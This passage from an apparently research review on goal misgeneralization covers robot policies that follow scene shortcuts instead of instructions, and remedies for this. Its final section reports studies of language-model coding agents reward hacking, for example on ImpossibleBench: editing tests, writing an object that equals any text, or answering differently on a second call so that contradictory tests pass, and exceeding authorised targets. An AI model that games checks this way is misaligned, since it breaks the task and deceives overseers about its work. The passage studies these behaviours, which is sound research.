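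The gap between the two models is small on average but larger in some tasks. In the four tasks where the object started on a plate, the model without instructions averaged 42.0% and the ordinary model 58.5%. In the five where it started on a tray, the model without instructions scored slightly higher, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Lian and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on recordings of physical robots in varied surroundings. The model without instructions predicted the recorded actions with an error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary model. They take this as a sign that shortcuts exist even in varied data, but the error was more than 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions also helped considerably. In a simulation that neither model had trained in, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model scored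 55.2%, presumably by using its instructions.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Giving the robot a different instruction is a more direct test than giving it none. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, feasible instructions for LIBERO scenes. Some name an object that was only in the background during training, and others name an object the researchers added. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, also records whether the robot does the scene's original task instead.

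| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The second column of figures could partly reflect a lack of skill, since the new tasks may need unfamiliar grasps. In the last column, the robots skilfully completed a task nobody had requested, so a lack of skill can't explain those figures. This is goal misgeneralization in agents that have a goal input.

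To test whether familiar objects were drawing the robots away, Fang and colleagues removed the original target from 15 of the scenes and repeated the same instructions. On average across the three models, the robots touched the named object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the gain may come from having fewer objects in the scene, since even a robot that grabs at random would then pick the named one more often.

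The problem also occurred on a physical robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In one scene, the main task was to pick up the middle of three identical cups in a row. The robot went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven of ten when told to take the right one. The same imbalance in training did much less harm when the targets looked different. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials of the two rarer tasks.

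Another scene tested whether the robot would stop partway through the main task, which was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often added the banana too.

### Two ways to strengthen the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, *counterfactual action guidance*, applies classifier-free guidance to the robot's predicted movements, with the equivalent of λ = 0.5 for π0 and π0.5. The method uses a prediction made without an instruction, which comes either from the same policy given an empty instruction or from a separate model trained without instructions.

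For π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, the robot touched the named object in 30.8% of trials without guidance, 40.5% with guidance using the empty instruction, and 46.3% with guidance using the separate model. Success rates were 13.2%, 16.8% and 21.7%, respectively. On the physical robot, guidance with the separate model raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

Guidance also made the robot clumsier. With the empty instruction, it reduced how often π0.5 completed the original task from 60.9% of trials to 43.5%, but reduced how often the robot touched the original target only from 65.6% to 59.8%. Much of the apparent reduction in bias therefore came from the robot attempting the wrong task and failing. Guidance can't supply a missing skill. After training with no demonstrations of the alternative tasks, the robot scored zero out of ten on three of four such tasks, with or without guidance.

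Developers of image generators usually prepare them for guidance by hiding the text in some training examples. When Fang and colleagues did the same with π0.5's instructions, the share of trials in which the policy touched the named object fell from 39.3% to 9.5% in one group of tasks. The examples with hidden instructions apparently taught the policy to rely less on instructions.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, changes the training instead. It aims to increase

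log π(a | s, g) − log p(a | s) = log p(g | a, s) − log p(g | s),

where p(a | s) is the probability of action a given only the scene. The difference is zero if the policy ignores its instruction, and positive if the action reveals something about the instruction that the scene doesn't. In practice, the method works as follows.

1. The researchers add 64 special tokens to the language model. Only the model's output at these tokens reaches the network that generates movements.
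2. The model reads its input in order, and each token can use only what comes before it. In one pass, the special tokens come after the image but before the instruction, so they depend on the scene alone. In another pass, they come after both.
3. The movement network learns to reproduce the demonstrations from each pass. Its errors in the scene-only pass don't change the language model, so they can't teach that model the shortcut.
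4. An extra reward encourages the scene-only tokens to make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone.
5. After training, the robot uses only the pass that includes the instruction.

LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar simulation. A physical test provides better evidence about instructions because Lian and colleagues used the same scene for all four vegetables, recording 100 demonstrations for each. With LangForce, the robot picked up and placed the named vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. This score still combines choosing the right vegetable with grasping it.

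It is less clear why LangForce works. The extra reward in step 4 is a rough substitute for the formula, since tokens that depend only on the scene can't contain anything about the instruction that the scene doesn't. Without that reward, the model still reached 61.3% in the unfamiliar simulation, so just over half of the gain came from the rest of the design. The formula also can't add information to the data, so if every scene determines its instruction, the method can only make it easier to learn a policy that uses the instruction.

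### Words that trigger a movement

Strengthening the instruction doesn't help a policy that has learned the wrong response to its words. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an example from BeTTER, a simulated benchmark with ten basic tasks and 60 variations.

In a coffee-preparation task, the robot has to pick up one of two objects, one red and one blue, with one above the other. Some instructions name a position and others a colour. When the training instructions named a colour, the red object was at the bottom. The test put it at the top, where the robot had already learned to reach. The robot is scored only on whether it grasped the correct object.

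| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GR00T-N1.6, a model from NVIDIA, was right only 5% of the time. A robot that ignored colour words would be right about half the time, so GR00T-N1.6 must have been highly responsive to them, even though it had almost no fidelity to them. It had learned that "red" meant moving down, and it moved down even when the object there was blue. The earlier ball-fetching robot makes the same mistake when it hears "red" and goes to the door.

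Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object under all four instructions. This might be a residual preference, although the upper object may simply have been easier to reach. A tester who never asked for blue would see the model's 95% for "red" and conclude that it followed instructions very well. π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that the word "red" pulled it down while the image pulled it up, but doesn't test this explanation.

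The paper attributes such failures to the models' small size and use of low-resolution images, both meant to let them react quickly. In its tests, shrinking a vision-and-language model from 8 billion parameters to 2 billion cut its score for locating described objects from 27.5 to 6.0. But a simpler explanation for the colour error is that the training data never distinguished "red" from "down". The researchers also kept GR00T-N1.6's vision and language networks unchanged while training it on BeTTER, so the parts that connect those networks to movement could learn the wrong rule without any loss of existing knowledge about colours.

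The models showed similar habits in other tasks. In one, they learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. They succeeded 52% to 58% of the time on these sequences, but only 0% to 15% of the time when instructed to pack fries and then a drink. Given the new instruction, they tended to start with the burger, as in every demonstration.

High LIBERO scores don't rule out such problems. The researchers compared three versions of a model with different pretraining, and all scored between 96% and 98% on LIBERO, including one with no robot pretraining. On CALVIN, a benchmark that tests models in an unfamiliar environment, they completed an average of 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 tasks in a row out of five.

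### Telling the two shortcuts apart

A robot that goes to where it usually finds the butter may be responding to the familiar scene, or it may be repeating a movement it associates with the word "butter". In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a pair of tests that distinguish these explanations. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a robot that chose correctly but dropped the object still counted as correct.

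The first test swapped the named object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in 42 of 200 trials. Both explanations predict a return to the old location, so this test can't distinguish between them.

In the second test, they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, one that was away from its own training location. The robot could then go to the scene's usual target, the named object's training location, or the named object itself.

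| Model | Trials | Scene's usual target | Named object's old place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models responded mostly to the scene, while the three π models responded mostly to the instruction but moved to a memorized location. When the instruction changed, π0 changed its destination in every trial but never reached the object the instruction named.

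This complicates Fang and colleagues' finding that π0 and π0.5 fall back on the scene's original task. LIBERO-Object puts each target in one of only two places, so a robot that goes to the remembered place of a newly requested object may find the scene's usual target there. LIBERO-CF would count this as a return to the original task. Some of the apparent vision shortcuts on LIBERO-CF may therefore have been remembered responses to words. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the requested object's remembered place differed from the usual target's place.

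### A policy that locates the object and reaches elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues then investigated why π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object when the other models never did. A vision-language-action model represents the image, the instruction and the planned movement as tokens, and *attention* determines how much each token draws on the others. In π0.5, the tokens for an object's name attended to the moved object 6.4 times as strongly as to an average part of the image, compared with 0.8 times in π0. So π0.5 could usually locate the named object, although it mostly reached for the object's old location.

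The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. Image tokens can attend to the instruction and pass information from it to the movement tokens, or the movement tokens can attend to it directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and measured the effect with a stricter count, which excluded two tasks in which the moved object happened to be at another training target's location.

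| Routes available | Reaches to moved objects, out of 200 | Reaches in the original scenes, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 200 |
| Direct route only | 0 | Not tested in this series |
| Route through the image only | 64 | 199 |

The route through the image sends the arm towards the object, while the direct route pulls it back to the memorized place. Using only the direct route, π0.5 reached the object in 213 of 250 separate trials in the original scenes. Either route therefore usually works in these familiar scenes, and training there does little to favor the image route, which locates the object.

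A further experiment supports this account of the direct route. In a task with orange juice, Zhang and colleagues let only the movement tokens read an instruction that named a different object. The gripper closed where the second object had been in all 50 trials, compared with 30 of 50 when the tokens read no instruction. Blocking the direct route in π0 didn't help, because that model had little ability to locate named objects.

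These results explain why strengthening the whole instruction can fail. π0.5 starts with random movements and refines them in several steps, with the network predicting a correction v at each step. Guidance like Fang and colleagues' amplifies everything the instruction contributes, including the pull towards the old place. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, *pathway-separated guidance*, treats the two contributions differently at each step.

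1. Calculate v as usual.
2. Calculate it again with the image tokens unable to read object names. The difference, v_g, is the contribution of the route through the image.
3. Calculate it a third time with the movement tokens unable to read the instruction. The difference, v_d, is the contribution of the direct route.
4. Replace v with v + 5v_g − v_d, which amplifies the first contribution and removes the second.

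The method needs no further training and no information about where the object is. The table compares it with Fang and colleagues' method, applied to π0.5 with an empty instruction.

| Method | Reached moved objects | Completed tasks with moved objects | Completed original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0.5 | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| Guidance on the whole instruction | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
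| Pathway-separated guidance | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |

When the target was a tin of soup, guidance on the whole instruction reduced successful reaches from 21 of 50 to 5. The gripper mostly closed on butter that stood in the soup's old place. Guidance on the whole instruction can still work well when the scene is the main problem. On the LIBERO-CF tasks that involve spatial instructions and background objects, it produced slightly more correct reaches than the new method (41.9% against 38.8%).

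Zhang and colleagues chose the weights 5 and 1 using some of the tasks in their tests. Reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on trials where neither the task nor the starting arrangement had been used to choose the weights. But the method can only amplify an ability the policy already has. It added very few reaches in π0, and none for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name didn't direct the model's attention to the right object.

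### How far the results support the sceptical hypothesis

The sceptical hypothesis predicts that an agent will keep using any cue that stayed the same throughout training, even if its goals varied. LIBERO-Goal comes closest to testing this, because policies need their instructions to score well on it, while each object stays in its usual place.

Zhang and colleagues moved three of the named objects in this scene and left their old places empty. All the models had reached these objects every time in their usual places. OpenVLA-OFT reached 5% of the objects moved less than 20 centimetres and none of those moved more than 30. π0.5 reached 100% and 24%, respectively. Having several goals in one scene had made the policies respond to instructions, but it hadn't taught most of them to find the objects.

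Ten goals are far fewer than the millions in XLand, where objects' starting positions also varied between worlds. The robot results therefore show what happens when goals vary and positions don't. They leave open whether a much larger goal space would vary the positions as a side effect, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts. In some cases the robots' training was also deliberately narrow, as with the 20-to-1 ratio of demonstrations in the cup test.

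All of these policies learned mainly by imitation, which never penalises them for bringing the wrong object. Reinforcement learning would correct their tendency to go to an object's usual place, but only if the objects sometimes moved during training.

Narrow final training isn't the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues examined π0 and π0.5 after both had learned from large robot datasets but before they were trained on LIBERO. When objects were moved, their names still directed attention to the right place in π0.5 but no longer did so in π0. This difference remained after both models were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Something in the earlier training or design of π0.5 preserved its ability to locate named objects, but the comparison doesn't identify what.

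## Experiments that vary the number and pairing of training goals

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence about causes than comparisons between finished models such as π0 and π0.5, but researchers who find that more variety helps may have varied different things. Suppose a robot has practised ten instructions in ten rooms, one instruction per room. Its trainer can add goals by adding ten new instructions, each in its own new room. She can add scenes by repeating the original instructions in ten new rooms, again one per room. Or she can add goals per scene by giving all ten original instructions in every room. Only the last change prevents the robot from inferring the instruction from the room alone, and so raises H(g | s) above zero.

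### Why pooling datasets can strengthen shortcuts

Many robot policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from datasets that each have their own robots, rooms and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that three policies trained on this collection all went to pick up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. Training had included both tasks, but in different sub-datasets.

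Xing and colleagues blame two features of such collections. Scenes and instructions vary little within each sub-dataset (low *diversity*), and sub-datasets differ greatly from one another (high *disparity*). Together these leave the data in isolated clusters, which they call *fragmentation*. To measure diversity and disparity, they convert images into lists of numbers and score the similarity of two lists, x and y, as e^(−t‖x − y‖²), where t is a positive scaling parameter. The score is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for very different ones. Diversity is 1 divided by the average score for pairs within a sub-dataset, and disparity is 1 divided by the average score for pairs from different sub-datasets. By this measure, even a robot dataset designed for variety was orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary image collections. Of 182,158 tasks in the pooled robot data, only 165 overlapped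 between sub-datasets.

Their formal argument shows how pooling can create a spurious correlation that none of the sub-datasets contains. Let u stand for whatever determines the right action, such as the instruction, and v for something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Suppose there are two equally large sub-datasets, that u and v are independent within each, and that the two have no instructions or camera angles in common. The camera angle then reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which is worth one bit of information about the instruction. As a share of the average entropy of u and v, this is

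2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset. If each sub-dataset has one instruction and one camera angle, C is 0 and the share is 1, so the angle settles the instruction completely. If each has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely angles, C is 8 and the share falls to a third.

In the same calculation with 16 sub-datasets, each with its own four instructions and four angles, the camera angle reveals four bits instead of one, and the share rises to two thirds. The number of goals grows from 8 to 64, but each scene still allows only four. A policy trained on this data does not have to tell a spoon from a can if the two are never alternatives in the same scene.

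Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for sub-datasets that overlap, which falls to zero when every instruction and every angle occurs in both. This limit holds if the shared instructions and angles are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general. Suppose 99% of one sub-dataset's requests are for the spoon and 99% of its recordings come from the left camera, while the other has the same proportions for the can and the right camera. Every combination occurs, yet the camera predicts the request about 98% of the time. A little overlap may therefore have little effect, as in the earlier test with three cups, where one demonstration of each alternative wasn't enough to offset 20 of the main task.

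A correlation makes a shortcut possible but does not guarantee that a policy will learn it. Xing and colleagues suggest that policies learn the visual shortcut because images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. In a simple linear model, doubling the distance between a feature's two clusters roughly doubles the initial speed at which the model learns from that feature. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) similarly reports that when either of two cues would be enough, a robot policy uses the one with a head start.

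### Breaking the link between camera and instruction

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO tasks in which a robot moves a bowl to a plate. One sub-dataset paired one range of camera angles with one set of starting positions for the bowl, and the other used different angles and positions. They then tested positions from one at angles from the other. Widening the range of angles, bringing the two ranges closer together and adding positions each made two vision-language-action models rely less on shortcuts, and the models went from no successes to some. But each scene contained only one bowl, so a robot could succeed by finding it without reading the instruction. The tests therefore show a camera angle overriding what the robot could see, but they are weaker evidence about how it used its instruction.

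Adding camera angles could also hurt performance. When the number of angles rose from two to ten but each task had its own angle, one model's success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero, because the added angles gave the policy a more precise cue to the task.

A test on a physical robot arm is more informative about instructions, because the robot had to choose between two bags on the table. The researchers trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right one. They then swapped the cameras. People watched the videos and scored each attempt from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

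| Change to the training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 20% |
| Demonstrations of a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Generated images of each demonstration from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The generated images directly supplied the missing combinations, whereas after the third object was added, the robot still never practised with either bag from the other camera. But each camera now came with two possible instructions, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose an object, and it apparently kept doing so when asked for the bags. This is some of the best support for the optimistic hypothesis, because adding one goal corrected mistakes about two others. The new goal probably helped because it appeared in both scenes. If the third object had appeared only on a third camera, each camera would still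 have come with a single instruction.

The experiment had only ten trials per condition, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Editing images to swap objects between recorded scenes lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

Xing and colleagues also note that the developers of π0.5 largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in which they fixed some factors and systematically varied others. This may help explain why π0.5 located named objects better than π0 did.

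### Writing new instructions for old recordings

Recording several tasks in every scene is expensive. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead add invented alternatives to existing recordings:

1. They find moments at which the robot began a new movement, such as a turn.
2. A vision-and-language model looks at the image from that moment and proposes something else the robot could have done, along with a simple command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be to go to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
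3. A smaller policy, trained only on simple commands, produces a short movement that carries out the command.
4. The image, the new instruction and the new movement become a training example.

The same image now appears with several instructions that require different movements. Earlier, H(g | s) gave an upper limit on how much an instruction can reveal about the action. Glossop and colleagues derive a lower limit. If c is the simple command, then

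I(g; a | s) ≥ H(c | s) − H(c | g, s).

If four commands are equally likely at a junction and each instruction identifies which one applies, the instruction provides at least two bits of information about the action. Vague or wrong instructions leave more uncertainty about the command, which weakens this guarantee. People judged about 70% of the invented instructions to be accurate, and most of the errors were about how the movement related to the surroundings.

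The augmented data still raised a wheeled robot's success by 27%, presumably in percentage points since the success rate roughly doubled, on 27 navigation instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen and a park. The comparison policy had the same design and was trained on the same recordings, with instructions that described what the robot had actually done. It mostly drove sensibly but without following its instructions.

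When other objects lay on the table, a robot arm also succeeded about twice as often with the augmented data as without it. When the table was otherwise clear, both versions performed about equally well. This helps to rule out the explanation that the augmented policies did better simply because they had more training examples. If the extra examples had made the arm more skilful in general, it should have improved on the uncluttered table too.

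The invented instructions add goals to a scene but don't move anything in it. They couldn't correct the robot that had learned to reach downwards in response to "red", because the red object would still be at the bottom of every image. The invented movements are short and come with no new images, so the policy is never trained on what to do after it changes course. When someone walked in front of the wheeled robot, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, and it often failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the missing images and the policy's slow reactions.

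Driving data have the same weakness if each scene comes with a single expert route. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier system, SimLingo, paired the same view with alternative instructions and actions to counter this. In the paper's own tests, models often carried out one request but failed at its counterpart, which is consistent with relying on the scene rather than the request. The paper cautions that controlled training comparisons are still needed to establish how much of the failure this explains.

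### More words and more tasks

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) varied the number of goals in an earlier experiment, reported in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. Their agent stood in a simulated room with two objects and received instructions such as "find a box" or "find something that is not a box". They trained it on positive instructions about every object but negative instructions about only some, then tested it on negative instructions about the rest.

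| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy on practised words | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent trained on six words did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five training objects, which fits every training scene but excludes any new object. To learn this way from 100 words, an agent would have to remember 99 objects for each negative instruction, which may have made the intended meaning easier to learn.

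Changing the agent's view while keeping its goals the same also had a large effect. In a flat grid world, agents practised putting three objects on a bed and then had to do the same with seven others. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw the whole grid from above and 60% when the view moved with them. In a three-dimensional version, they succeeded 63% of the time. Hill and colleagues suggest that a view centred on the agent makes it easier to reuse behaviour in new situations. The number of goals an agent needs may therefore depend on how it perceives its surroundings.

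Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks a small transformer needs before it stops relying on the ones it has seen. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model receives up to 16 examples of inputs x and answers y = w · x + noise, and has to predict each answer from the examples before it. It can do this in two ways. It can compare the examples with all M tasks from training and average those tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

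exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can ignore the training tasks and estimate w afresh by a standard method called ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X and y contain the examples so far.

Models trained on few tasks used the memory-based method, which gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Raventós and colleagues found a *task-diversity threshold* between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks pushed the model towards memorising them below this threshold but towards the general method above it, even though memorising would still have produced a lower training error.

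The threshold varies with the training setup. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow growth given how quickly the space of possible tasks expands. Penalising large weights during training lowered the threshold.

This is encouraging for the optimistic hypothesis, since training produced a general rule even where a narrower one would have scored better. But the inputs x came from the same distribution for every task, so the "scene" didn't reveal the task. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of training on many goals when each appears only in its own setting. The model also inferred its task from examples instead of receiving it as a goal input.

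The training tasks also pointed in every direction. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) restricted training tasks to directions within a certain angle of a chosen one, then tested the model on tasks pointing in almost the opposite direction. The model succeeded only once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the length of w. A large number of similar tasks may therefore not be enough. However, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that when tasks share a particular simple structure, diverse training can lead to success even in regions that training never sampled.

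Nobody has established a comparable threshold for agents that act. *Vintix* (2025) trained an agent to improve by trial and error on 87 tasks, and the agent generally couldn't handle significantly new tasks. The paper notes that even studies of toy problems used many more tasks, but it didn't vary the number of tasks.

Adding goals can also slow learning. In a version of the survival game Craftax, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* found that a standard reinforcement learning method did worse as the number of goals grew, because each step of experience taught the agent about only one goal. A method that learned about every goal from each step performed about equally well as the number of goals rose beyond about 150. A few goals went against the trend. For example, agents got better at making a stone pickaxe when they had more goals, probably because some of the others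 were useful steps towards it.

### Varying goals and scenes separately

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world in which an agent receives a description of an object and has to make it by combining others. Tasks could differ in the layout of the walls and objects, the objects in a recipe, or the structure of the recipe. The researchers trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched them to a new set that differed in one of these respects. For all three, more variety in the training tasks made success drop less at the switch. In a second environment with continuous movement, training on 1,000 assignments of objects to recipes instead of 1 cut the drop from about 95 percentage points to 50.

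Variety was less helpful over a long series of switches. Agents with the most varied training stopped improving on new tasks, although they kept improving on old ones. These results don't show how much the agents used their goal descriptions, because the grid contains the starting ingredients for the current goal and an agent could sometimes work out what to make by looking at them.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, gave the robot policy π0.5 further training on between 1 and 144 simulated tasks of picking up household objects. With the largest sets, success rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects and by up to 39 points with new objects. They then added either more scenes for a single object or more objects with one scene each. Extra scenes helped most in new scenes, while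 extra objects helped most with new objects. Only extra objects raised success above the original policy's in both cases.

These gains depended on the training method. The successful methods used a critic to estimate how much reward each action would bring. When π0.5 instead imitated its own successful attempts, it improved much less on unfamiliar tasks. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from better grasping, since practice with spatulas appeared to help with forks and knives. A robot can get better at lifting forks without becoming more likely to choose the fork when someone asks for it.

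Scene variety mattered more in two studies of imitation learning. *EgoVerse* (2026) kept the amount of data fixed and found that adding scenes was the most reliable way to improve predictions of people's movements, though it didn't test these policies on a robot. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) compared ways of sampling the data for a robot model's initial training. In tests with visual distractions, the model scored 0.30 when the sample preserved variety in both scenes and skills, 0.23 with less variety in skills and 0.18 with less variety in scenes. Robustness to visual distractions therefore seems to depend more on varied scenes, and handling a new object more on practice with other objects.

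### Comparing the three kinds of variety

| What increased | Experiment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Hill and colleagues: 6 to 100 words with "not" | Accuracy on new words rose from 40% to 78% |
| Goals | Raventós and colleagues: number of regression tasks | Above the threshold, the model learned a general method |
| Goals | Korniak and colleagues: more objects, one scene each | Success rose with new objects and in new scenes |
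| Scenes | Korniak and colleagues: more scenes, one object | Success rose in new scenes but barely with new objects |
| Scenes | Xing and colleagues: 2 to 10 camera angles, one per task | Success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero |
| Goals per scene | Xing and colleagues: a third object filmed by both cameras | Success with cameras swapped rose from 20% to 75% |
| Goals per scene | Glossop and colleagues: invented instructions for recorded scenes | Success roughly doubled, but not where the scene gave the task away |

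The categories overlap, because adding goals without adding scenes also increases the number of goals per scene. Hill and colleagues' agents could receive either a positive or a negative instruction about the same pair of objects, so they always had a reason to read the instruction, and training with more words then helped them interpret it. In Korniak and colleagues' experiment with one scene per object, the extra goals may have improved only how well the robot grasped objects.

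An agent can succeed with a new object or in a new room through skill alone. The tests with swapped cameras and with several objects on the table come closer to measuring fidelity. None of these experiments tested for residual preferences, so they don't show whether more goals per scene would remove a preference that never reduces the agent's reward.

It is also unclear how many goals each scene needs. The earlier success formula suggests that the second goal matters most, because with two goals a policy that ignores its instruction already fails half the time. Xing and colleagues increased the number of bowl positions in each sub-dataset from one to five, but each added position came with 200 more demonstrations, so the effect of extra goals is hard to separate from the effect of extra data.

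## Language-model agents when the instruction and the scorer disagree

In XLand, the goal formula was also the reward function, so no test there could distinguish an agent that follows its goal from one that follows its reward. Language-model agents make such a test possible. Systems such as GPT-5 and Claude read a written task and work on it with tools such as a code editor. Their developers pretrain them on text, then train them by reinforcement learning on a great many tasks, often using a program to score the results. For coding tasks, the program usually runs *unit tests*, which check whether code gives the expected output for particular inputs.

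The agent's goal input is its written instruction, which changes from task to task, but every task has a scorer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that working out what the scorer rewards therefore helps an agent score well in many training environments. Like Cotra, they doubt that a wider range of tasks would remove this habit.

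### Tests that contradict the instruction

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the unit tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instruction. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts integers with certain properties. For one range the right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A second version of each task keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it. Code that follows the instruction fails both versions, so an agent can pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instruction.

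The benchmark uses 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software repair tasks from SWE-bench. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the original correct fix no longer passed the tests. Agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. The main instructions told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and forbade editing the tests or writing code just to get past them.

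GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. It passed 54% of those with contradictory tests, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, while GPT-4.1 rarely passed them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Pass rates were generally lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered answer.

The rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and on whether the agent had a way to report the problem. The table shows results for tasks with contradictory tests.

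| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
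| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated on more than 85% of the short problems when the instructions mentioned only the specification and told them not to modify the tests. The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

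Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The drop in cheating also doesn't show that the agents had stopped trying to pass the tests, since an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't see. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the solvable tasks and reduced cheating most in models like Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests.

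Newer models vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that on impossible coding problems Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. A prompt discouraging cheating lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, even after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

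OpenAI gave two models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in such tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

### Preference, ambiguity or error

An agent might pass an impossible test because training taught it to value passing, because the instruction was ambiguous, or because the agent made a mistake.

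Few of the passes were simple mistakes, because passing usually takes skill. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. Agents also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so cheating wasn't mainly a response to difficulty.

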